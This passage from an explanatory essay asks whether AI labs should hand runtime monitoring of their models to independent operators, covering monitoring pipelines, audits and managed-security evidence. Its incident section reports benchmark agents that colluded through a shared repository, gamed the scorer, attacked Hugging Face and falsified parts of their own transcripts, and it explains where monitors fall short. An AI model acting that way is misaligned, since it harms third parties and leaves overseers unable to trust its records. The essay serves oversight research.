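# Should AI labs hand the monitoring of their deployed models to independent operators?

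## How deployed AI models are monitored today

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. While their models are in use, these labs continuously check what the models and users do, which is called runtime monitoring. They do this because testing before release misses some failures that show up only in the full variety of real-world use, as OpenAI notes in presenting one of its methods for reviewing conversations.

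AI labs monitor their deployed models themselves. A lab's staff decide what counts as a problem, run the software that looks for it, read what the software finds, and choose what to do and whom to tell. The case for giving some of that work to an outside organisation became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models on an internal test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own models were behind it.

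### One session, from log to report

Suppose an engineer at a lab asks a coding agent to repair a broken program. A coding agent is a model that can run commands and change files as well as write text. The agent tries a few fixes, finds that it doesn't have permission to open a file, and looks for another way to access it.

The lab's systems log the session. A full log holds the engineer's prompts, the model's outputs, every tool call (a command the model runs or a service it contacts) and, if the lab keeps it, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This reasoning can be very important because the commands alone might look like routine troubleshooting even when the agent has written that the file is off limits and that it will try to get it anyway.

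Nobody could read every log, so software screens them first. The screen may be a classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, or a full language model told what to look for. Anything it marks for further review is an alert. Even a good screen produces many false alarms, or alerts on harmless activity, because harmful sessions are rare. In a hypothetical day of ten million sessions, a hundred of them harmful, a screen that catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly marks one harmless session in a thousand would produce 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Anyone who monitors for rare events has the same problem.

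Triage means deciding which of those alerts to investigate, and how soon. Software can do much of this, but a person reviews the serious cases. Whoever reviews the engineer's session needs to know things the log may not contain, such as whether the engineer was allowed to access the file, or whether the team had asked the agent to test the permissions.

Someone then has to decide whether to act, which might mean sending a note to the engineer, suspending an account, or pausing the model. Some responses need no human decision. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI's systems automatically stop a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. It also says that in research work, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

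The last stage of monitoring is reporting what the model did. The people who train it need to know, and there may also be victims to warn, regulators to notify and a public with an interest in knowing. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports on conduct it had seen over the previous six months. ("Misalignment" means that a model's aims or conduct depart from what people intended.) Laws have begun to cover this stage too. OpenAI (2026) presents its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers incident response, as its response to rules that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

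### Misuse, misbehaviour and the moment of checking

In the example, the agent was at fault, not the engineer. This is misbehaviour, in which a model acts against what its developer or user intends. In misuse, a person uses a model to do harm, and the model may be doing exactly what that person wants. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had misused its model, Claude, in attacks on about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. Google's threat intelligence staff publish similar reports on government-backed groups that use its Gemini models.

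Misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model call for different evidence and different remedies. A misuser may spread a project over many sessions and accounts that each look innocent, so the reviewer has to connect them, and the remedy is to act against the customer. When the model misbehaves, the user may be the injured party and the best witness. OpenAI has a review method based on this idea, in which a reasoning model reviews real conversations and looks for signs in users' reactions that the deployed model failed them, including failures the users had not noticed. Banning a customer does not fix a fault in the model, because every other customer has the same model.

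Monitoring can also happen either before or after an action takes effect. A check beforehand holds up a command or answer until it passes, which can prevent harm outright. But it also adds delay, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work, so labs have reason to keep these checks quick and narrow. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, for example, screen the text that goes into and comes out of Claude, and can cut off an answer partway. A review afterwards can take longer, read the whole session and compare it with others, but if an agent has already copied a private file to a public website, the review can only limit the damage.

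"Deployed" covers both public use and use inside the lab, and monitoring differs between the two. In public use, the lab monitors enormous numbers of strangers, whose conversations are often private. Inside the lab, the users are its own staff, but the models may be newer than any on sale and may have access to the lab's code and computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls for close monitoring of behaviour in internal deployment and protection against both misuse and misalignment in external deployment. It treats research, where OpenAI trains and tests models, as a separate stage whose main protection is containment in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. The Hugging Face attack began in the research stage, where models are not deployed in either sense.

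### OpenAI's monitoring in March 2026

Four months before the attack, OpenAI had described a system for monitoring coding agents inside the company, which covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, and it received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and chain of thought. It reviewed actions after the agent had taken them, and more serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

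OpenAI reported that its agents could be too eager to work around restrictions in order to finish a task, and that some had tried to upload files to the public internet. It had not detected sabotage or scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. How reassuring this is depends on how well the monitor could detect such behavior, and there was little evidence on that. The monitor had flagged everything that employees independently reported, and more, but employees would also have missed an agent that hid its conduct well. The monitor was also itself a model, so it might have had the same faults as the agents it monitored. OpenAI partly addressed this by running several monitors on each session, including older models.

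The 99.9% figure was a share of internal coding traffic, so it is not evidence about models in training or under test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures skill at hacking. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to retrieve a "flag", a bit of data that proves it got in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the test could show the full extent of their abilities. The models attacked Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

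METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of how AI agents at OpenAI began messaging one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some had tasks that the benchmark's designers had mistakenly made impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents noticed traces of one another in a shared software repository and began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

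Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify flags obtained this way, so they tried to fool it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew on OpenAI's own report to reconstruct what the company knew and when. Her dates, joined to METR's for the attack itself, give this sequence:

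| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 12–13 July | Many agents' runs end and activity falls away |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related calls between programs |
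| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI traced the attack to its own models nine days after it began and four days after the victim went public. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test while the agents were at work. The monitoring detected something on 19 July, when the attack had been over for most of a week. Activity leading up to the breach went back to May, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

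OpenAI reported that its system for monitoring chains of thought would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if the version in place by August had been running in July. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that, on this account, the monitoring was not running at the time, so the breach does not show that in-house monitoring was tried and failed.

OpenAI is judging its own system here, on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and METR did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. Still, METR's evidence makes the claim believable. In their written reasoning, the agents openly discussed joining the attack and recognised that it lay outside their assigned tasks, so a monitor reading those passages as they appeared would have had ample grounds to raise an alert. But the agents had also researched how to alter the records of their own work,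 and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated were falsified in places, though only on a small scale. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Reading the logs would probably have caught this attack, but a monitor that relies entirely on them depends on a record that the agents were trying to edit.

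The problem in July was therefore primarily that the test was not monitored. An outside firm that OpenAI had hired to monitor only its deployed models would not have been watching the test either. The incident does not show whether an outside firm would have objected to leaving the test unmonitored or would never have heard of it.

### What OpenAI changed

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In late October OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a new description of its internal monitoring. The new system has four automated layers followed by human response, whereas the March system centred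 on a model reading logs and a person reading the worst of them.

The lowest layer consists of activation probes. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces each word, and a probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a concept in those numbers. The next layer is a model-based reviewer, which developed from the March monitor. After that come an investigative agent, a stage of automated investigation, and finally a response by people. Designers usually arrange monitors in this order because of the computation they require. A probe adds little to the model's own computation, so it can run on nearly everything, while an investigative agent needs much more and is reserved for the few sessions that earlier checks have flagged.

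Probes could address the weakness that METR found, because they measure the model's computation and do not depend on what the agent writes or later rewrites. Henry, who builds probes, makes this argument but acknowledges that he has not yet shown that his own hold up against agents that know about them. Nobody seems to have taken such a measurement in the July incident, and by the time METR arrived, it could not question the main model involved.

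OpenAI has also widened its checks on its monitors. It now lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system to find its faults. These checks are much more demanding than comparing alerts with employees' complaints. OpenAI still runs the monitoring system, but its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how it has let outside assessors in to examine its safeguards and monitoring.

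### The nearest existing comparison

Companies have long paid outside firms to watch their computer systems for attacks and sometimes respond to them, an arrangement called a managed security service. The client's machines send records to the firm, whose software screens them. The firm's analysts, usually working in shifts around the clock, sort the alerts, investigate the worrying ones, and phone the client or, if the contract allows it, act immediately, for instance by disconnecting an infected laptop from the network. Companies buy the service because a night shift of skilled analysts is expensive, and because a firm with many clients sees attacks that any one of them would rarely meet. The stages, from log to report, are nearly the same as in an AI lab, and so are the practical difficulties, which include frequent false alarms, outsiders' access to confidential records, and deciding who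 may shut a system down. But the comparison is weakest in what the firm looks for, because a security firm mostly looks for intruders, whom its client wants caught, whereas a firm monitoring a lab's models would look for faults in the lab's own product and for customers the lab might have to turn away.

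## What handing over would mean, and the argument for it

An AI lab that wanted outside help with monitoring could do anything from buying software to hiring a team with authority to pause its models. A good argument for buying the software may not support hiring the team.

### Five steps

Here are five arrangements, in order of how much the lab gives up.

| Step | What the outsider does | What the lab keeps |
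|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Sells monitoring software | Runs the software, sets its thresholds, reads its alerts, acts on them |
| 2. Outside staff | Supplies analysts who sort alerts under the lab's managers | The software, the rules and every decision |
| 3. Second monitor | Screens a copy of the logs with its own software and analysts, and reports to the lab | Its own monitor and the power to act |
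| 4. Main monitor | Does the daily screening, triage and investigation | The power to act, and perhaps some spot checks |
| 5. Sole monitor | Runs the only monitor, and can block actions, suspend accounts or pause a model | Building and selling the model |

The engineer's coding agent looked for a way into a file it had no permission to open. If the lab runs a monitoring tool and has set it to ignore file permissions, the session raises no alert and nobody outside the lab learns of it. Hired analysts might notice the session and object, but their supervisor works for the lab and can tell them to move on. With a second monitor, an outsider's analysts judge the session for themselves, whatever the lab's staff concluded. This is the first arrangement with an independent operator, meaning an outside organisation that runs monitoring day to day and that the lab does not control.

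When two monitors run at the same time, each can catch what the other misses, and reviewers can later investigate why only one raised an alert. A lab that hands over its main monitor loses that comparison. If it hands over the sole monitor, it also loses the final decision on whether a model keeps running, since the operator could pause a model that the lab's managers think is fine. Here, "full handover" means that an independent operator runs the sole monitor and has the power to act on what it finds.

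Real contracts would be messier than the arrangements in the table. A lab could let the operator of a second monitor pause a model in an emergency, or hand over the monitoring of agents used by its own staff and continue to monitor its customers itself.

Companies already make a similar choice about internal audit, the department that checks whether a company's controls work and reports to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare staffing it with employees, outsourcing it entirely, and mixing the two. They favour a mixture for AI labs, with an employee in charge who brings in specialists. They cite the bank Monzo, which fully outsourced its audit function in 2018 but had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The parallel with monitoring is loose, because alerts are more urgent than audits. But Monzo's history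 suggests that a company may outsource a job mainly to get it started.

### Operators and other outsiders

Most of the outsiders now working with labs are assessors, who examine a lab's models or safeguards but do not run them. For instance, a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors for internal agents, but the monitors remained Anthropic's throughout. If assessors stopped work for a week, the lab's monitoring would continue and only outside knowledge of how well it works would become slightly out of date, whereas if an outside operator of the main monitor stopped, that week's sessions would go unread.

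Assessing a lab's monitoring is different from operating it, even when assessors work at the lab continuously, because they can do so without being responsible for any alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs host assessors continuously and give them the same access as employees who do similar work. These assessors would check whether the lab's monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether the monitors reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff follow up properly.

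An auditor measures a company against its own claims or an agreed standard and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. A software vendor supplies a tool and leaves the client to use it. A regulator has the legal power to make a company cooperate.

The term "monitoring" has no settled usage. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a kind of audit and finds that public bodies often do auditors' work themselves. In aviation, public bodies design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges the auditors.

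### Watcher, a tool from an assessor

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme, and the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, names it as a source of outside assessments. Apollo has also argued that outside evaluators need deeper access to frontier models (Apollo Research, 2026), and it sells Watcher, a monitor for coding agents.

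Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes how Watcher checks each action before the agent takes it. Fixed rules approve or refuse about 55% of actions outright. A cheap language model screens the rest and sends the doubtful ones, about 6% of all actions, to a more capable and expensive model, which scores their severity from 1 to 10 and makes the final decision. Out of 100,000 actions, Watcher blocks fewer than 100.

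The customer controls nearly everything else. It chooses the score at which Watcher blocks an action, adds its own rules, and can swap in other models to do the checking. Findings go to the customer's security team, and the customer can host the whole product on its own machines, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*. A lab that used Watcher to monitor its engineers' agents would therefore be buying a tool, and Apollo might never find out if the lab ignored every alert.

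Even so, the tool's default settings reflect some of the vendor's judgement. On Apollo's severity scale, an agent that reads a file of passwords for no good reason scores 5, and one that overwrites the history of a team's shared code scores 7. At the default threshold of 6, Watcher lets the first agent continue and stops the second. A customer who never changes the settings leaves that choice to Apollo. The default model for final decisions is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so if Anthropic bought Watcher and kept the defaults, a Claude model would make the final decisions about other Claude models.

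Apollo reports that in a test on 1,965 tool calls, Watcher caught 93% of high-severity failures and blocked no harmless actions. Apollo made the test by inserting failures into real sessions, and adjusted Watcher until it did well on Apollo's own evaluations. Customers will probably get somewhat worse results.

An assessor that also supplies monitoring products would be assessing its own work if it examined a lab that used them. Gomez and colleagues point out that financial regulators already know this problem from audit providers that also sell consultancy or tools.

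### Continuous verification

Auditing can come close to operating from the other side. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits by how much confidence they give, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** typically takes a few weeks. Auditors test one system from outside and take the company's statements largely on trust.
- **Level 2** takes months. Auditors interview staff, read internal documents and rerun some of the company's tests.
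- **Level 3** lasts for years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything.
- **Level 4** is continuous verification, designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. It requires tamper-evident logs, checks on the computing hardware, unannounced inspections and continuous monitoring of every system that bears on risk.

They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, and that levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought level 4 might be possible in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

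Level 4 auditing is close to being a second monitor, because it involves continuously monitoring every risky system and might use much of the same equipment. It remains auditing because the auditors check whether the company's claims are true, for example that it has no hidden training runs. The company still sorts its own alerts and answers for them, and would keep doing so if the auditors were away.

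The two scales also differ in that the assurance levels measure how far a sceptic can trust a conclusion about the company, while the five steps measure who does the work. A lab could make an outside operator its only monitor but leave a whole computing cluster out of the data it sends, and an operator with no right to inspect the lab would not know. Full handover without something like level 3 or 4 access could therefore leave the public knowing less than a good audit would.

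### Who has proposed what

No lab or author seems to have proposed full handover. The prominent proposals all add outsiders to monitoring that the lab keeps.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) replied that Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR, one of the evaluators, has over it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar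 commitment.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership with Accenture, a consultancy, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic made clear that this is not a handover, writing that "The safety of our models remains our responsibility." The Frontier Model Forum likewise holds that outside assessments "do not replace" a lab's internal safety processes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that regulations and standards also typically give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI, with outsiders adding what they can.

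Some proposals would shift more power from labs to government. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as The Decoder reported. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants the US government to secure permanent places inside labs for third-party evaluators. The evaluators would investigate incidents and observe how the lab makes decisions, but they would have little authority, and officials would decide what to do with their findings. Under both proposals, labs would still review the alerts from monitoring their own models.

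The lack of a proposal for full handover is only weak evidence against it. Embedded assessment is now widely accepted, even though nobody had tried it at a frontier lab before March 2026.

### The argument in eight premises

Since nobody has made the case for handover in full, it has to be put together from its parts. It needs eight premises:

1. Labs have reasons to look for problems, or to act on them, less than the public would want.
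2. Outsiders can detect problems as well as the lab can.
3. Outsiders can be free of the lab's control.
4. The outsiders' own incentives are sound.
5. Outsiders can see the logs they need at acceptable risk.
6. Their findings lead to timely action.
7. Other people can find and correct their failures.
8. Replacing the lab's monitor is better than adding a second one.

The less a lab hands over, the fewer of these claims it needs to accept. A lab that buys a tool needs to believe only that the tool detects things well, while one that hires outside analysts must also trust them with its logs. The claim that replacement is better matters only for the main or sole monitor, so the case for a second monitor depends on all the other claims but holds without this one. But if outsiders cannot be free of the lab's control, the lab will still control the monitoring after handing it over.

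The premises are also matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a lab monitors 60% of the activity that matters, catches 90% of the harmful sessions in it, and acts on 80% of those. It deals with about 43% of all harmful sessions. Now suppose an operator covers 95% of the activity but catches only 70% of the harmful sessions because it knows the lab's systems less well. The total falls to about 40% if the lab acts on 60% of what the operator reports, and rises to about 47% if it acts on 70%. These figures are invented, but they show that an operator need not match the lab at detection if the lab has left much of the activity unmonitored, and that better coverage achieves little if nobody acts on the findings.

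### Do labs have reasons to look away?

The theoretical case for the first premise is that a lab pays the whole cost of monitoring but would bear only part of the harm that monitoring prevents. Suppose another $1 million of monitoring would prevent $3 million of expected harm, a quarter of which would fall on the lab. The lab would save only $750,000, so it has a financial reason not to spend the money, even though the public would want it to. Stein and colleagues base the need for outside auditing on the same point, that AI developers can severely harm people who never agreed to it.

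But if half of the harm in this example fell on the lab, monitoring would save it $1.5 million, and it would buy the monitoring without any prompting. Whether a lab would do so therefore depends heavily on how much it loses when its models do damage, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that the losses can be large. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it "temporarily slowed model development" and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result. A lab that expects similar losses in future has a strong selfish reason to monitor its agents.

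Labs also have to weigh more than money. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, says the company is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally appoint a majority of the board. These arrangements give Anthropic's directors more room than most to accept a loss for the sake of safety, but they do not remove the pressure from rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its competitors if it cannot use AI to speed up its own AI research. This is one commentator's reading, and it concerns the pace of development. Still, a company under that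 kind of pressure would probably feel it at least sometimes when an alert threatened to halt a research project.

A more specific reason for a lab to look less is that looking creates records. Charnock and colleagues note that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach that it had commissioned from a security consultant. They also warn that voluntary outside assessment may expose labs that agree to it to legal and reputational trouble while protecting those that refuse. A lab's own monitoring raises the same problem, because a lab that investigates every odd session will build up a longer record of its models' misconduct than a competitor that investigates less.

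Whether the public learns what is in the file depends largely on the lab. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes information about internal use as leaving the company only when the company chooses to disclose it, so outsiders cannot reliably tell which models its staff are using or what those models have done. Public use is easier to see, because customers, researchers and journalists can use the product, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that data on where and how people use the models are limited and often come from voluntary reports. Outside checks can also be optional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for third-party vetting of its safeguards, because its framework left most of that vetting to the developer's discretion.

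The law has started to narrow this discretion. California now requires frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But developers still write the California summaries themselves, and an auditor who comes once a year will not find out about an ignored alert until long afterwards.

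The best evidence on the other side is that labs have sometimes acted against their own interests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed its model development and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research work in its offices to investigate what its agents had done, as Charnock and colleagues describe. A lab determined to hide whatever is bad for business would be unlikely to have let them in.

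It is less clear how far the example applies to runtime monitoring. Slowing development or admitting investigators is a large decision, and OpenAI made it when the attack was already public. Deciding how to handle an alert about an agent on an internal project is a small decision, which a tired reviewer may make and nobody outside the company will hear about. A company that is strict about the large decisions could still be lax about the small ones.

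Labs have also disclosed incidents that embarrassed them. Besides OpenAI's six reports on misbehaviour, Charnock and colleagues describe three cases that Anthropic made public after the Hugging Face attack. Its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and got into the systems of three organisations, which Anthropic did not notice at first. These cases come from testing, not deployment, but they show that a lab will sometimes report on itself when it could perhaps have kept quiet. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because the incidents that labs keep to themselves aren't counted.

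The first premise is therefore right about labs' reasons, but nobody knows how often labs act on them. The premise is probably strongest for internal use, where outsiders see least and acting on an alert may mean stopping the lab's own research. It is weaker for misuse by the public, since victims and journalists can expose a lab that fails to look. An assessor with access to a year of a lab's alerts could test the premise by checking how many serious ones the lab investigated, how quickly it did so, and whether it was slower when the remedy would have delayed a product.

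## Whether outsiders detect as well as in-house teams

The second premise is that outsiders can detect problems as well as the lab can. Even if labs sometimes ignore problems, an outside monitor helps only if it is good at finding them. No outside firm seems to have run a frontier lab's monitoring, so the nearest evidence comes from managed security services.

### How a managed security contract works

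The provider starts by placing sensors on the client's network, or software on its laptops and servers. A network sensor compares passing traffic with a long list of rules. Each rule describes a suspicious message by its source, its destination, its protocol, and the text or code it contains. When traffic matches a rule, the sensor sends an alert to the provider's analysts, who work in a security operations centre.

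Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied this process at a provider that monitored hundreds of networks. The provider bought rules from two vendors and wrote others itself, about 130,000 in total. In roughly nine years of records, the rules raised more than 62 million alerts. Analysts thought 1.2% of these deserved a closer look and grouped them into about 150,000 incidents. They found that 16% of the incidents were false alarms and 9% posed a significant risk to the client. Just 0.5% of the rules raised more than 80% of the alerts, and most rules never raised any.

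So most of the work is discarding alerts, and a provider that does this badly will either miss attacks or swamp its client with false alarms. Good detection rules make this filtering easier. The provider in this study was Fox-IT. Its parent company, NCC Group, reports that the rules Fox-IT wrote itself were more precise than the ones it bought, meaning that a larger share of their alerts were real.

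When an incident looks serious, the analyst escalates it, which usually means contacting the client. A provider with many clients keeps a playbook for each, listing what to report and to whom. A service-level agreement sets standards for the provider, such as how soon it must report an incident, and specifies which data the client will hand over. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven operations centres, five of which belonged to outside providers. A lead analyst at one provider said it could only monitor and notify, and had no authority to shut anything down. Others said that analysts tend to report too much, to be safe.

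Clients of outside monitoring services pay partly for night cover. PwC's *Cyber Managed Services* argues that in-house monitoring is often fragile and hard to keep going around the clock. PwC is advertising its own service there, but independent research also suggests that in-house teams can be slow to find attacks that begin outside working hours. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the in-house security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois, where nine people protect more than 17,000 users. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the team's discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning and were most frequent on Mondays. A provider with a proper night shift would probably have found some of these attacks sooner.

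### Staged attacks

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK, stages attacks to test how well security firms detect them. It first tested managed services in 2022, with an attack modelled on the group OilRig. In June 2024, MITRE (2024) published results from a second round of tests, on eleven providers. The attacks in that round imitated menuPass, a Chinese espionage group, and an affiliate of the ransomware gang ALPHV/BlackCat.

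The test lasted five days, and the providers did not know in advance whom MITRE would imitate. Bitdefender, one of the participants, says the attack had 43 steps, from the first break-in to the encryption of files, and that each provider used its own tools and reported in the form its clients would receive. MITRE measured speed by the time stamp on each provider's first relevant email because, as Palo Alto Networks explains, nobody can alter it afterwards.

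MITRE does not rank the participants, but CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #4*, a trade commentary, put CrowdStrike well ahead. By its count, CrowdStrike reported about 93% of the techniques it could have reported, in about 4 minutes on average. Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks took about 24 minutes and SentinelOne about 40, and all three detected less. Sophos, another participant, says it sent 24 emails during the test, while the others averaged more than 120 and some sent more than 300. These companies all sell managed security and quote figures that favor them. CyberCompare adds that MITRE changed its method after 2022 and published detection times for the first time in 2024, so the two rounds cannot be compared to tell whether providers are improving.

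The test is good evidence that skilled outsiders can follow most of a complicated attack within minutes on someone else's network. It also suggests that the choice of provider matters a great deal, since the slowest of these four took about ten times as long as the fastest. But no in-house team took the test, so the providers can't be compared with one. The conditions also made detection easier. Every provider knew that an attack was coming, and the company under attack existed only for the test. It had no forgotten servers, odd working hours or staff with strange but legitimate habits, so a provider lost nothing by not knowing its client.

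### Insurance claims and real breaches

*InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), from the insurer At-Bay, draws on claims data from more than 100,000 policy years. One ransomware gang, Akira, accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. Sixty percent of Akira's victims had leading endpoint detection software, which records activity on each computer and raises alerts. The only victims that escaped full encryption of their files also had a managed service watching those alerts day and night. Two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at the weekend.

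At-Bay sells such a service, and it reports that none of its monitoring customers made an Akira claim that year. It doesn't report how many victims escaped encryption, or how many had a managed service and lost their files anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the service helped. It also doesn't compare managed services with in-house teams that work around the clock. Adam Tyra, At-Bay's security chief for customers, made the advantage sound smaller in an interview for Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. He said that managed detection has no close substitute, but also that companies not ready for it can get almost the same protection from an effective endpoint tool.

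Sophos commissioned a study that comes closer to comparing outside monitoring with in-house monitoring. The research firm Vanson Bourne collected details of 282 insurance claims from 232 organisations with 50 to 3,000 employees, Tech-ish reported. A typical claim was $75,000 for organisations with a managed service, $500,000 for those that had detection tools but no managed service, and $3 million for those with basic endpoint protection alone, according to TechMoran's *Sophos: MDR Dramatically Cuts Insurance Payouts*. The first two figures are the most relevant here, because both groups had detection tools and differed mainly in who watched them.

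There are several reasons not to take the nearly sevenfold gap at face value. Sophos sells managed detection. Vanson Bourne's *The impact of cybersecurity products and services on cyber insurance claims* (2025) describes the work as a survey of security decision makers and business leaders, so the amounts come from clients' reports rather than insurers' records. Most importantly, companies that outsource differ from those that don't. A company willing to pay for overnight analysts probably also keeps better backups and installs updates sooner, and either habit would reduce its losses regardless of who monitored its systems. Companies might also hire a provider because they know they are targets, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. The groups may also differ in size, which could account for part of the gap because an organisation with 3,000 employees can lose far more than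 one with 50.

Marsh McLennan (2023), an insurance broker, analysed a larger body of claims data and linked several security controls, including monitoring, to a lower chance of an incident. But it counted companies as having monitoring whether they ran their own operations centre, hired a provider, or did both, so its results can't be used to compare in-house and outside monitoring.

The figures on who finds breaches have a similar limitation. They come from Mandiant, a Google-owned business that investigates serious intrusions. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in 14%. In ransomware cases, where attackers want the victim to know, the attackers' share was 44%. Half of these intrusions went unnoticed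 for at least 14 days.

These shares cover both companies that monitor themselves and companies that pay a provider, so a breach reported by an outsider can't be counted as a success for outsourced monitoring. The outsider may be the police, a business partner or another victim. OpenAI, for example, began investigating its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Mandiant also sees only the cases bad enough for someone to call in investigators. Its figures do show that in-house detection is a fairly low standard to match. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, for example, network monitoring caught seven of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with its alerts. Account holders and other outsiders or tools caught the rest, which mostly involved a stolen but valid account.

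This evidence supports the claim that good providers detect attacks well and that many companies are better off with one than with nobody watching at night. It doesn't show whether providers detect as well as in-house teams, because none of it compares what the two find in the same traffic.

### A hundred harmful sessions in a hundred million

Both in-house and outside monitors will face mostly false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits this result, for intrusion detection, to Axelsson. The earlier example of a day's monitoring used one screening stage, but a large AI service would use at least two, so the example is worth recalculating with two.

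Suppose a model handles 100 million sessions in a day, of which 100 are harmful. The first screen flags 90% of the harmful sessions, or 90, and one in a thousand of the harmless ones, or about 100,000. A second, more careful screen checks only the flagged sessions. It keeps 90% of the harmful ones, or 81, and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. Human analysts then read the remaining sessions, about 1,080 in total.

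According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, experienced human analysts working under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The last row below shows what those rates would give in the example.

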